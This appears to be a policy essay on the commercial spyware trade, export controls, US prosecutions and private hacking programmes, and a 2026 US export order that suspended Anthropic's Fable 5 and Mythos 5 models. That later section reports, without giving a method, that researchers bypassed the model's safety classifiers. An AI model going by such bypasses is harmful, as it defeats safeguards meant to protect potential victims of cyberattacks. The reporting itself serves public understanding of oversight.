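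Steven Feldstein and Brian Kot of the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, found that at least 74 governments obtained spyware or digital forensics tools from private firms between 2011 and 2023. They classed 44 of these as autocracies, and 56 of the 74 had bought from firms based in Israel or connected to it. Their inventory relies on published reports, so it omits governments that kept their purchases secret. It also includes tools that extract data from a phone the police already hold, which the Atlantic Council leaves out. Britain's cyber security agency estimated in 2023 that at least 80 countries had bought commercial intrusion software. The agency can draw on intelligence, but it did not publish a list of countries that others could check.

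Roberts and colleagues report that spyware vendors accounted for 64 per cent of the zero-day exploits in phones and browsers that Google's researchers found in 2023. For 2024, Google counted 75 exploited zero-days of all kinds, attributed 34 of them, and linked eight of those to customers of spyware vendors. The two figures do not show a decline in the trade, because the 2023 share covers only phones and browsers. Google also suspected that vendors had become better at hiding. Investigators can count only the zero-days they detect, and one zero-day may be used in a single attack or thousands.

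None of these counts measures revenue. Newspapers and think tanks often repeat an estimate that the industry earns $12 billion a year, which Roberts and colleagues traced to a 2019 newspaper article that gave no source.

### Does the market make states more equal?

A government that lacks skilled hackers can buy spyware within months, when developing its own would take years. Ethiopia is one of the poorest countries to have bought spyware. Files that a hacker took from Hacking Team in 2015 included a $1 million invoice to Ethiopia's cyber intelligence agency. By then, Citizen Lab had found the company's spyware aimed at Ethiopian journalists in the United States and Belgium. Ethiopian police could not search or arrest them there, so without the spyware the government would have struggled to spy on them.

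Vietnam seems to have been more ambitious. In 2023 Amnesty found that an account on X had posted Predator links in replies to members of the US Congress and other foreign officials, and suspected that people working for the Vietnamese authorities were behind it. There is no evidence that any of the links worked. The operators had a good tool in Predator but lacked the skill to use it discreetly, and posting the links in public exposed the operation.

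Buying intrusion tools can expose a state's secret operations to its supplier. Amnesty International attributes the customer system code-named Eagle to Kazakhstan because the malicious links imitated Kazakh news sites and the target was in the country. If that is right, a foreign company's support staff could watch Kazakhstan's secret operations as they happened, and one of its employees recorded them in a training video that later leaked. A state that built its own tools would avoid this exposure, though its own staff could still leak secrets. Amnesty has also found Pegasus on the phones of four Kazakh activists. If Kazakhstan was responsible for those attacks too, it had two suppliers, which would make it less dependent on either but expose it to both.

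Customers' dependence on a vendor's home state is easier to see with NSO than with Intellexa. Israel barred Estonia from using NSO's Pegasus against Russian phone numbers, according to The New York Times, and Estonia had no way to remove the restriction even though it is not a poor country. Saudi Arabia's system reportedly began to fail when its licence expired. Intellexa's customers were less exposed to this kind of control because no single state controlled the company, although American sanctions could still interrupt their service.

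The market has therefore narrowed the gap between states much more in surveillance of individuals than in espionage against governments. Ethiopia gained real power over people who had fled abroad. There is much less evidence that buyers gained useful intelligence on stronger governments, though successful espionage seldom becomes public. The states with the best intelligence services also have tools that nobody sells.

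### The shared rules

In 2013, members of the Wassenaar Arrangement added an entry to their common export list covering the systems that create, deliver and control intrusion software, and the technology for developing it. The entry leaves out the intrusion software itself, because otherwise a victim who carried an infected phone across a border would be exporting a controlled item.

Security researchers objected that the Wassenaar Arrangement's definition of intrusion software covered their own work. The definition was, roughly, code that evades detection or defeats a device's protections in order to take data or change how a program runs. Sergey Bratus and other computer scientists argued in 2014 that this described techniques defenders also use. A researcher might need a licence before sending a foreign software company a working demonstration of a flaw, which would remain unfixed in the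 meantime. The US Commerce Department proposed strict rules based on the definition in 2015, but withdrew the proposal after receiving hundreds of mostly critical comments. In 2017 the Arrangement's members exempted the disclosure of flaws and the response to cyber incidents, and the United States adopted its version of the control in 2021.

The researchers were right about the drafting, and the amendment met much of their objection. The remaining weaknesses have more to do with membership and enforcement. The arrangement is not legally binding, each member decides whom to license, and some enforce the controls loosely. Israel, Cyprus and North Macedonia, where Dilian's companies worked, are not members. However, Israel copies the lists into its own law, and Cyprus is bound by EU rules.

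The European Union's 2021 dual-use regulation binds member states. It allows a national authority to require a licence for unlisted surveillance technology that may be used for internal repression or serious violations of human rights, and an exporter who knows of such a use must tell the authority. But national governments still decide on the licences, so a government that wants to help a vendor can. Greece acknowledged in 2022 that it had licensed exports of Predator to Madagascar. A European Parliament committee concluded that Greece had also facilitated the export of Predator to Sudan, where the Rapid Support Forces, a militia reported to have committed war crimes, abused it. The regulation mainly controls what leaves the EU, so it would have done little to protect people targeted in Greece.

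Britain and France began the Pall Mall Process in February 2024 to bring states, companies and civil society groups together to discuss intrusion tools. In April 2025 more than twenty states, not including Israel, backed a voluntary code of practice on how they should control exports, choose vendors and oversee their own use of the tools. Like the Montreux Document, the code is not enforceable in court, but it covers governments' own purchases, which export rules do not cover.

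It also names intermediaries, grouping resellers, distributors, brokers and system integrators together. In their 2026 study of intermediaries, Roberts and colleagues object that it pays little attention to what each of these does. Requiring resellers to identify the original vendor might have exposed the Mexican contracts, but would have little relevance to a broker who sells an exploit to another broker. In March 2026 the participants were still working on a separate code for the industry.

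## The United States as prosecutor and buyer

In March 2023, two years before the Pall Mall code, the United States restricted the spyware that its own agencies may buy and use. It trains many of the people who work in the intrusion market, and it pays private firms for exploits, which are code that takes advantage of software flaws. It has prosecuted people who took those skills or exploits to other buyers. In August 2026 President Trump ordered a programme under which American companies will hack foreign criminals on the government's behalf.

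### Project Raven

In 2009 the United Arab Emirates hired CyberPoint, a Baltimore contractor, to help it build a signals intelligence agency equivalent to the US National Security Agency. According to *Prosecuting Project Raven* (Van Grack and Folio, 2021), an analysis by two former Justice Department lawyers, CyberPoint staffed the effort, which became known as Project Raven, with more than a dozen former US intelligence operatives. The State Department approved the work through a technical assistance agreement, which is the type of permission that covers services under US arms export rules (ITAR). The agreement allowed CyberPoint to collect information from communications systems inside and outside the Emirates but not to target Americans.

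The team first targeted members of the Islamic State. Its targets later included foreign governments, reporters and human rights activists, and its collection swept up Americans' messages, reportedly including emails of Michelle Obama, then First Lady. Some staff raised concerns and helped write a policy on Americans' data, but the team did not always follow it.

In late 2015 an Emirati company, DarkMatter, took over the project. CyberPoint warned the staff that anyone who stayed would need a new licence, but several stayed without one. Three of them, Marc Baier, Ryan Adams and Daniel Gericke, arranged for DarkMatter to buy zero-click exploits from two American companies and supervised their use against phones.

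Prosecutors charged the three in September 2021 with conspiring to commit computer fraud and to provide unlicensed "defense services". Under the ITAR, a hacking system can count as a defence article, and helping a foreigner to design, develop or operate a defence article is a defence service. An American needs permission to give that help even if no equipment leaves the United States, so the charge covered the men's expertise as well as what they delivered. The Justice Department had never before charged hacking as a breach of the ITAR. Van Grack and Folio think the charge made no real difference to the men's punishment, and that prosecutors included it largely to warn others.

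The export charge also suited a case that involved an ally. Prosecutors had to prove that the men knowingly worked without a licence, but not that the Emirates had spied on the wrong people. But the charge offered little to the activists whose phones the team had attacked, because it would have failed if DarkMatter had held a valid licence for the work.

The case ended in a three-year deferred prosecution agreement, under which prosecutors drop the charges if the defendants keep to its terms. Baier, Adams and Gericke agreed to pay $750,000, $600,000 and $335,000 respectively, according to Zetter Zero Day's *Former NSA Hacker Describes Being Recruited for UAE Spy Program*. The Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *3 former U.S. officials charged in United Arab Emirates hacking scheme* reports that they also had to cooperate with investigators and cut their ties with Emirati intelligence and police agencies.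 They also lost any chance of another US security clearance.

This was lenient for men who had received an explicit warning. Van Grack and Folio explain the leniency by noting that some of the worst conduct seems to have begun under CyberPoint, while the State Department's approval was in force. The defendants could have told a jury that they were only continuing work they believed was lawful, and many colleagues who had done similar work faced no charges. The government's weak supervision of the licensed firm therefore made it harder to convict the unlicensed one. In 2022 the State Department barred the three men from ITAR work for three years, and Congress restricted the jobs that former intelligence staff may take with foreign governments for 30 months after they leave.

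### The Trenchant theft

L3Harris, the contractor that tried to buy NSO's technology in 2022, already owned an exploit maker. In 2018 it had bought two Australian firms, Azimuth Security and Linchpin Labs, and merged them into Trenchant, which sells hacking tools to the United States and its close allies. Peter Williams, a former employee of Australia's signals intelligence agency, joined the business in 2016 and became Trenchant's general manager in October 2024.

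Zetter Zero Day's *The Sad Decline of Trenchant Exec Who Had Everything* uses court documents to reconstruct what the Trenchant executive did. In April 2022 he wrote under a false name to Operation Zero, a Russian broker that advertises the Russian government as a customer, and agreed to sell it a Trenchant exploit for $240,000. By mid-2025 he had sold eight components under contracts worth up to $4 million and received about $1.3 million of that. The contracts promised him further payments if he updated an exploit after a software maker fixed the flaw.

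Trenchant kept its tools on a network with no connection to the internet. That stops a remote hacker but not an employee with a portable drive. Williams had "super user" access and could see all the files and activity logs. Trenchant learned of the leak only in October 2024, when the FBI told it that a foreign broker had some of its code. The company then had Williams oversee the internal inquiry and fired one of his subordinates, who denies taking anything.

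Williams sold the last component for $500,000 in June 2025, days before he met FBI agents to discuss the theft. He told them how a thief had probably removed the code from the network. When the agents confronted him with the evidence in August, he admitted that he had taken the code that way himself.

Williams pleaded guilty to two counts of stealing trade secrets, and in February 2026 a judge sentenced him to 87 months in prison. According to the Justice Department's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*, he admitted causing his employer a $35 million loss. His lawyer argued that the exploits were unclassified commercial products, and that nobody had shown Williams knew they would reach the Russian state. The judge answered that theft from such a company "necessarily implicates national security". But the offence was theft from Trenchant, so prosecutors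 could prove it without showing what Operation Zero's customers had done with the code.

On the day of the sentence, the US government also sanctioned Operation Zero, its owner and a company he had since set up in the United Arab Emirates, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Former Defense Contractor Boss Gets 7+ Years for Selling Zero Days*. Sanctions cannot recover the code, and Williams kept selling even after he found that a South Korean broker was reselling some of it.

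In 2026 Google described Coruna, an iPhone-hacking toolkit of 23 components. A surveillance vendor's government customer used it first, then Russian spies used it against Ukrainians, and finally Chinese criminals used it to try to steal money. Two former L3Harris employees told TechCrunch that Trenchant had built at least part of it, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *L3Harris faces scrutiny over lapses in downstream due diligence*. Schneier on Security's *Possible US Government iPhone Hacking Tool Leaked* (2026) calls it speculation that Williams was also to blame for Coruna's spread.

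Prosecutors put Williams's earnings from Trenchant during the thefts at more than $2.25 million, so good pay did not keep him honest. *The Business of Containment*, Karpf's essay on governing offensive cyber firms, argues that these firms cannot rely on their managers' character. It calls for boards with an independent veto, two separate approvals for each operation, and a log that nobody can alter. These are sensible ideas, but the log helps only if it is read by someone who does not report to the thief, and Trenchant gave that job to Williams himself.

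### What the 2023 order forbids

President Biden signed Executive Order 14093 on 27 March 2023. The White House said at the time that foreign operators had used, or were suspected of having used, commercial spyware against at least 50 US officials in ten or more countries.

Its main clause bars an agency from making operational use of commercial spyware if the agency determines, on credible information, that the product poses a significant counter-intelligence or security risk to the US government, or a significant risk of improper use abroad. The first risk can arise if someone has used the spyware against government computers or staff, if the vendor keeps or passes on data without permission, or if a foreign government that spies on the United States controls the vendor. For the second, the agency has to consider whether a foreign government has used the vendor's spyware to intimidate journalists,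 activists or political opponents, or to track Americans without legal safeguards. It also has to consider whether the vendor sells to governments that the State Department has reported for systematic repression.

The clause gives vendors a way out, because the agency should weigh whether the vendor has dealt with the risk, for example by cancelling the contract of a client that misused the product. A related clause bars agencies from getting a third party to use spyware that the agencies may not use themselves.

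The procurement clause is less strict, requiring an agency to review an intelligence assessment of the product before buying and to consider the same risks and whether the vendor has proper controls against misuse. Other clauses require agencies to report within the government on their purchases and use. An agency head can waive the ban for up to a year in extraordinary circumstances if there is no feasible alternative. Testing and research are exempt, and this exemption would have covered the FBI's Pegasus licence if the bureau only wanted to evaluate the product, as it claimed.

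The order's definitions also limit it to remote access to a device, so it doesn't cover tools that extract data from a phone already in an officer's hands. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the agency that arrests and deports people who are in the United States unlawfully, has set aside $96 million for such tools from the Israeli company Cellebrite, according to The Daily Beast's *ICE Quietly Splurges Cash on Phone-Hacking Technology*.

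The order lets each agency judge its own purchases without publishing its reasons. This makes it looser than the ban on buying from firms implicated in abuse that Deibert describes.

### ICE and Paragon

Paragon, an Israeli company founded in 2019 by veterans of the country's signals intelligence unit, presented itself as the responsible alternative to NSO and said it sold only to democracies. Its spyware, Graphite, is known mainly for reading encrypted messages on a target's phone. In September 2024 ICE signed a one-year, $2 million contract with Paragon's American subsidiary. Wired reported the deal within days, the White House began reviewing whether it complied with the 2023 order, and in early October ICE told the company to stop work.

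In December 2024 AE Industrial Partners, a private equity firm in Florida, agreed to buy Paragon for about $500 million, plus more if the business did well. It planned to combine Paragon with REDLattice, a cyber contractor in Virginia. American ownership weakens the argument that a foreign government controls the vendor, but it does not address past misuse by clients.

Evidence of misuse appeared the next month, in January 2025, when WhatsApp said it had disrupted an attack with Graphite on about 90 people, including journalists and activists. The Italian targets included Francesco Cancellato, editor of the news site Fanpage, and Luca Casarini and Giuseppe Caccia, from a group that rescues migrants at sea. Citizen Lab later confirmed that the phone of Cancellato's colleague Ciro Pellegrino had been infected. In June 2025 an Italian parliamentary committee found that the intelligence services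 had lawfully used Graphite on the two rescuers, but found no evidence that the services had targeted Cancellato. Paragon said it had ended its Italian contracts after the government refused its help in checking his case. Italian officials gave a different account, and nobody has publicly established who attacked the journalists.

ICE lifted the stop-work order on 30 August 2025. A lawyer could defend that decision under the 2023 order, since Paragon now had an American owner and had cut off the client in question. But nobody outside the government could check whether ICE had reasoned this way. Senator Gary Peters is a senior member of the committee that oversees ICE. In July 2026, nearly two years after the contract, he was still asking the agency why it had bought spyware that can covertly take control of a phone, according to CBS News' *Sen. Gary Peters wants ICE to explain why it bought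 spyware*. He also asked whether ICE had used it inside the United States, Shaw (2026) reports in *Sen Peters Demands Answers on ICE's $2 Million Graphite Purchase*.

### Should companies carry out the attacks?

The US cyber strategy of 6 March 2026 promised to "unleash the private sector" against hostile networks but did not authorise companies to attack for the government. An executive order signed the same day called for a plan against foreign cybercrime groups. A presidential memorandum of 12 August then gave companies that authorisation, according to *Expanding Cyber Capabilities Against Transnational Crime* (Clarke, Daskal and Kelleher, 2026). A memorandum directs the executive branch and is not a law passed by Congress.

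The Departments of Justice and Homeland Security will vet American companies and contract with them for the programme. A company can gather threat information and propose an operation, but one official from each department must approve it, and the company needs written direction from the government before starting. The company might break into a criminal group's systems to collect information unnoticed, or disrupt and destroy them. The officials may not approve anything likely to kill or seriously injure people or to amount to a use of force under international law. Companies must also post a bond of at least $1 million, which they can lose if they break their contract, according to ExecutiveGov's *Trump Signs Memo Expanding Private Cyber Ops Against TCOs*. The two departments had 60 days, until 11 October, to settle the detailed procedures.

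Deibert, who directs Citizen Lab, had argued against such a step in April. Company executives, unlike military commanders, need not notify Congress of offensive operations, so Congress might have to subpoena them, and they would plead commercial secrecy. Firms with several government clients could expose one client's operations to another, and their own staff could steal from them, as an NSO employee reportedly did when he tried to sell the company's source code. To win contracts, firms would hoard flaws in widely used software and in the equipment that runs power grids and water plants. Other states might also retaliate against the companies' staff, as Israel did in 2019 when it bombed a building in Gaza that it said housed Hamas hackers. He also argued that firms would use autonomous AI systems to cut costs, which would make accidental escalation more likely.

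The White House cites the scale of cybercrime to justify involving companies in offensive cyber operations. *President Trump Authorizes Private Sector Participation in Offensive Cyber Operations* (Coker, 2026) notes that American consumers reported losing more than $20.8 billion to cyber-enabled crime in 2025, and that the memorandum describes companies' abilities as "historically" underused. Thirty experts who met at Dartmouth also saw an opportunity to expand operations through companies, at first only against some cybercrime. The argument is most persuasive in that limited form, because many of the criminals live where American police cannot arrest them and security companies already watch their servers. Even Deibert accepts that contractors take part in almost every other aspect of military and intelligence work.

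The August programme answers one of his objections fairly well. He feared that the United States would shed responsibility for attacks, much as Russia tried to do with Wagner. But a company acting on written instructions and under government control is the clearest case for attributing conduct to a state under Article 8 of the rules on state responsibility, so the approvals would make it harder for the United States to disown an operation.

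The Trenchant case supports Deibert's argument on counter-intelligence. L3Harris is a large contractor with close ties to the agencies it serves, yet a manager at its subsidiary stole eight components. Government employees are not clearly safer, however. Joshua Schulte, a CIA engineer, gave WikiLeaks a large part of the agency's hacking tools in 2016 and is serving 40 years. The programme would increase the number of people able to steal such tools. The hoarding problem also predates the programme. In 2016 the FBI unlocked a terrorist's iPhone with a tool made by Azimuth, which later became part of Trenchant. The FBI then said it could not put the flaw through the government's review of which flaws to disclose, because it had not bought the technical details.

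Project Raven is the supporters' best example, because few legal employers at home could use the men's skills. A supervised American programme might have kept some of them. Pay would have been an obstacle, since Karpf puts the top salaries at $1 million a year, tax-free. Raven itself began as a supervised programme, but its general permission left the choice of targets to the client. The new rules require approval for each operation, which is an improvement if officials review each one closely.

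ICE's handling of Paragon is a bad sign for oversight of the new programme. Congress had trouble learning even basic facts about the agency's $2 million contract with the company, and ICE's parent department, Homeland Security, will now share the power to approve hacking by companies. Only the executive branch approves operations under the programme, and the memorandum gives Congress and the courts no routine role beyond the warrants that the law already requires.

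Identifying the right target will be hard too. Nick Carr, who ran a Microsoft team that tracked ransomware gangs, said on X that few organisations can reliably say who is behind a criminal attack. The programme covers foreign groups that are neither part of a government nor "wholly operated" under its direction, according to Mondaq's *Trump Administration Directs Establishment Of Program For Private-Sector Participation In Cyber Operations*. A company like i-Soon, which hacked partly on Chinese orders and partly on its own account, might therefore qualify as a target, and China could treat an attack on it as an attack on the state.

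The companies would carry much of the legal risk. Mondaq's *Cyber Offensive* notes that the memorandum's wording closely follows an exemption in the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act for lawful investigative and intelligence work by US agencies. A company that kept to its written approval could claim both that exemption and the *Yearsley* defence in an American court. After *Hencely*, a company that exceeded its approval would have much less protection. Neither defence would bind a foreign court, just as China's orders did not protect i-Soon's employees from American charges.

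## The June 2026 export order against Anthropic's models

In June 2026, the Trump administration used export law to take two American AI models off the market, two months before the president authorised companies to hack criminals for the government. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June. Three days later the Commerce Department required a licence before any foreign person could use it, and Anthropic switched it off for everyone. Commerce dropped the requirement on 30 June. It had published no rule, and no court had decided whether the order was legal.

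### The voluntary framework of 2 June

On 2 June, ten days before the export order, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which took a voluntary approach. He gave agencies 60 days to set up a classified process for testing the cyber capabilities of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers could choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and could work with officials to select those partners.

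The executive order states that it authorises no mandatory licence or clearance for new models. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that infighting over how restrictive and how mandatory the testing should be had delayed the order for weeks. But the disclaimer applies only to this order, and Commerce already had licensing powers under export law.

### The order of 12 June

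On 9 June Anthropic released one underlying model in two versions. Fable 5 was for the general public, and Anthropic used classifiers (smaller AI systems that check requests and answers) to block it from carrying out cybersecurity tasks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to selected partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's defensive cybersecurity programme. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic claims that Mythos 5 can find and exploit software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts.

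The government then learned that Amazon researchers had reported a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring a licence for any export, re-export or transfer of either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), reprinted from Bloomberg. He threatened criminal and civil penalties. He did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, but he cited laws that let the government control civilian technology that an adversary's military could use for intelligence. The National Law Review calls this the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

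The requirement covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so that evening it disabled both models for all customers, including Americans. Its older models stayed available.

Anthropic complied but objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It said that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass, and that other public models could find the same software flaws. It also argued that no developer can yet make safeguards impossible to bypass, so applying the same standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent statutory process based on technical facts.

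A senior administration official instead blamed the order on Anthropic's "recklessness" in dealing with the problem (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Politico reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted requests to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily (cited in Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Anthropic did not mention any such request in its statement.

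Both accounts can be true. If Anthropic's testing is right, Fable 5 was probably no more dangerous than models that Commerce did not restrict. The official's complaint was about the company's behavior, which may be a reason to distrust a supplier. But the regulation Lutnick cited concerns the risk that a product will reach foreign military intelligence, and that risk does not depend on how courteous the supplier is to officials.

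### How Anthropic got its market back

Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce officials on 15 June. Three days later, two Democratic and two Republican members of the House of Representatives sent Lutnick twelve questions in a letter published by the Office of Rep. Sam Liccardo (2026). They asked whether Commerce had tested other models against the same standard, whether it had asked Anthropic to fix the problem first, and what it would take to have the requirement removed. They requested a reply by 26 June.

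On that day Lutnick sent Anthropic a second letter instead of a licence. He dropped the Mythos 5 licence requirement for organisations on an attached list, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Bove puts the list at more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. Lutnick reserved the right to change it "at any time", and Fable 5 remained under export control. Commerce lifted the remaining restrictions on 30 June after a review of the security concerns, Miller (2026) reports in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Fable 5 was available again the next day.

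By then, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that, by its own figures, blocks the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases but also refuses harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. It had promised the government earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, so that officials could test the models and their safeguards before release. It had also promised to tell officials quickly about serious bypasses and to provide staff and computing capacity for joint research. Some of these commitments carried on testing arrangements that were nearly two years old.

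Anthropic presents these commitments as its own, and no published agreement makes them conditions for easing the controls. But when Lutnick eased the controls on 26 June, he cited the company's promise to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases", so the commitments were probably part of what Anthropic gave in exchange.

Kris sees technology companies' civilian and foreign customers as the source of their independence, but in June the government used that market to put pressure on Anthropic. The company's latest funding round had valued it at $965 billion, and it had filed confidentially to sell shares to the public. Bove points out that the risk of another shutdown could hurt the share sale. The Pentagon had already excluded Anthropic as a supplier, but the company still had a great deal to lose from Commerce Department action.

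### OpenAI's limited release

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 under similar limits on the day Mythos 5 returned to the listed organisations. Two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, had asked the company to offer the model first to a small group of partners. Axios calls this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. Its source said officials intervened because the model had "Mythos-like" capability. Lutnick also discussed the model with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and wanted to be sure the relevant parts of the government had tested and approved it.

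In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol*, OpenAI confirmed that it was limiting the launch at the government's request. It said the model could find flaws in the Chromium and Firefox browsers, and some of the building blocks of an attack, but had not produced a complete working attack on its own in tests. OpenAI objected to making such a process the long-term default because it kept the best tools from ordinary users and from people defending computer systems. Altman told staff he hoped for a wider release a couple of weeks later.

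Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI describes its restriction as voluntary, unlike Anthropic's. A source told Axios that OpenAI had been working with the administration on the release since before Anthropic's shutdown, which partly supports that description. But Commerce had shut down Anthropic's models two weeks earlier, and OpenAI would have known that refusing could hurt its business.

The accounts also differ on who chose the first users. Axios describes them as "government-approved", while OpenAI says only that it had shared their participation with the government. If officials could reject a user, the request worked much like a licensing requirement, but without a statute, criteria or right of appeal.

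### Was remote access an export?

Lutnick cited two legal grounds, which lawyers at Mayer Brown examine in an article on Mondaq. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The section requires consultation and public notice before Commerce identifies such a technology, and the House members asked whether Commerce had done both.

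The other ground is a provision of the Export Administration Regulations that lets Commerce send an is-informed letter when an item may be diverted to military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown thinks the models' reported abilities give this concern a factual basis, but it finds no precedent for using the provision to require a licence for every foreign person, whatever their country or purpose. Commerce could reply that operators of online services often cannot tell who is behind an account, though Lutnick did not make that argument in the passages that have become public.

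Both grounds rest on the assumption that using the model involves an export. When someone in Toronto asks Fable 5 a question, the question goes to a data centre and an answer comes back, but the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, stay where they are. Reddie (2026) says in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that access to a capability crosses the border while the technology itself does not.

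Commerce had taken much the same view for years. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, it treated remote use of cloud software as outside the export rules if the customer received no technology or source code. Anthropic's customers received answers from its models but not the models themselves. The three opinions were still on Commerce's website in June 2026.

The letter also covered "deemed exports". If an American firm shows controlled technology to a foreign engineer in the United States, the deemed export rule treats this as an export to the engineer's home country. The rule is harder to apply to an AI model, because an engineer who uses the model sees its output but learns almost nothing about how to build it.

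It is also uncertain whether Commerce's export controls cover models. Under the regulations, "technology" means information required to develop, produce or use another item, and Lutnick did not identify which item Fable 5 was required for. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 controlled model weights, but the Trump administration had announced it would not enforce the rule.

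Mayer Brown suggests that Commerce may have been concerned only with what the models could produce for an attacker. If so, the order would be closer to the Wassenaar controls, since a model that writes attack code is arguably a system for creating intrusion software. But Lutnick did not rely on those controls, and they would not have settled whether remote use counts as an export.

### The bill in Congress and the customer's lawsuit

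Congress was already considering whether to give the Commerce Department power over remote access. The House passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to the lawyer Scott Wise. It mainly targeted Chinese companies that rent advanced chips in foreign data centres, which gives them computing power they are not allowed to import. Two Republican and two Democratic senators had introduced the U.S. Senate's *Remote Access Security Act* (2025) a month earlier. The Senate version would also cover remote access to tools designed mainly for offensive cyber operations, and the use of spyware to undermine human rights, according to a summary by PolicyRisk. The power would expire after ten years unless Congress renewed it. The bill had not become law by mid-November.

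Mayer Brown reads the bill as a sign that Commerce lacked the power it used in June. That inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because Congress sometimes passes a law to remove doubt about existing law, and a vote by one chamber in 2026 is weak evidence of what Congress meant in 2018. *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, an analysis by the AI policy think tank IAPS, describes the bill as clarifying Commerce's authority and says it could affect how the department treats remote access to AI models. Commerce's own opinions are better evidence against the order, because they concern the statutes and regulations the department administers.

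Legion LegalTech, an American company that makes software for drafting legal documents and managing cases, sued the government in Washington on 23 June. It was building Fable 5 into its products and employed developers in Canada. Legion asked the judge to cancel the order and indicated that it would also seek an injunction against enforcing it, according to The Next Web (2026). It argued that no existing export classification covered access to an AI model in the cloud (TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*), and that the government had exceeded its powers under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and an emergency powers law (MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026)). The 2018 Act exempts most of Commerce's export decisions from the usual court review of federal agencies, so a challenger's best argument is that the department had no power to act at all.

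Legion dropped the case after Anthropic restored access. Its lawyer Diana Shutzer said the suit had been about whether an agency can shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process", as quoted in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. Commerce had lifted the order within a week of the complaint. A similar order could be lifted just as quickly, and an order lasting eighteen days can seriously damage a company yet end before a judge rules on it.

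### What Commerce did next

By early December 2026 Commerce had issued no general rule on access to frontier models, and no second letter like the one to Anthropic had become public. Some officials saw a wider use for export controls, however. In October Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, said they could keep AI developers in line (Stan, 2026, *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*).

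Commerce did regulate remote access to chips, in a rule released on 15 November. The rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, according to Commerce's export bureau, BIS (2026). Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any foreign data centre that provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. The data centre's operator can also be liable, even if it did not import the chips. WilmerHale doubts that the 2018 Act supports every part of the rule (*US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips*, 2026). Still, the legal argument for the chip rule is stronger than the one for the June order, because a chip in a Malaysian data centre has physically left the United States and Commerce can attach conditions to how its new owner uses it.

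The November rule also repealed the AI Diffusion Rule and, with it, the control on model weights, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). Oddly, Commerce has removed its published control on the weights, which a foreign state would need to run a model without Anthropic, but has not publicly given up its claim that it can stop a foreigner from querying the same model.

China took another route. On 16 October its commerce ministry proposed adding 40 technologies, including AI models, to its list of controlled exports, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). The ministry invited comments for a month but required companies to register such exports immediately. Chinese regulators also have to decide what counts as exporting a model, and their draft lists some of the transactions that do, such as selling the technology abroad or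 licensing it to a foreign company.

### Compared with an Israeli spyware licence

| | Israeli licence for Pegasus | US order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Who applies | NSO Group, before it markets or exports the system | Anthropic, after it had released the models |
| What is licensed | Supply of a surveillance system to a client state | Any foreign person's access to the models, even inside the United States |
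| Is each customer named? | Yes, the government that will use it | Mythos 5: a list of approved organisations from 26 June. Fable 5: no |
| Can supply stop after the sale? | Yes, but the client keeps a system that slowly fails | Yes, for every user within hours |

Both systems require the developer to apply for permission. NSO knows this before it approaches a customer, and Israeli law sets out reasons for refusal. Anthropic learned of the requirement three days after its launch. Lutnick explained how to apply but, as far as is known, not what would satisfy him. He eventually restored access by letter.

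Israel licenses spyware, a product with one purpose, whereas the Commerce Department restricted a general-purpose model because of one of its abilities. As a result, Legion lost a tool for drafting legal documents over a concern about hacking.

Naming customers works for Pegasus because NSO has few of them. Anthropic says it had deployed Fable 5 to hundreds of millions of people, and no official could vet them individually. Mythos 5, with its short list of organisations, is much closer to the Israeli model. A named customer can still choose improper targets, as Poland's anti-corruption bureau did. Anthropic is better placed than Israel's defence ministry to notice this, because requests to its models pass through systems it controls and it keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days to look for misuse.

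The order affected supply fastest. Anthropic turned off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 completely on the evening the letter arrived, whereas Saudi Arabia's Pegasus system reportedly deteriorated after its licence expired. Anthropic could do this only because it had kept the weights to itself. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, others can run the model on their own computers, and Commerce cannot recall it by writing to the developer.

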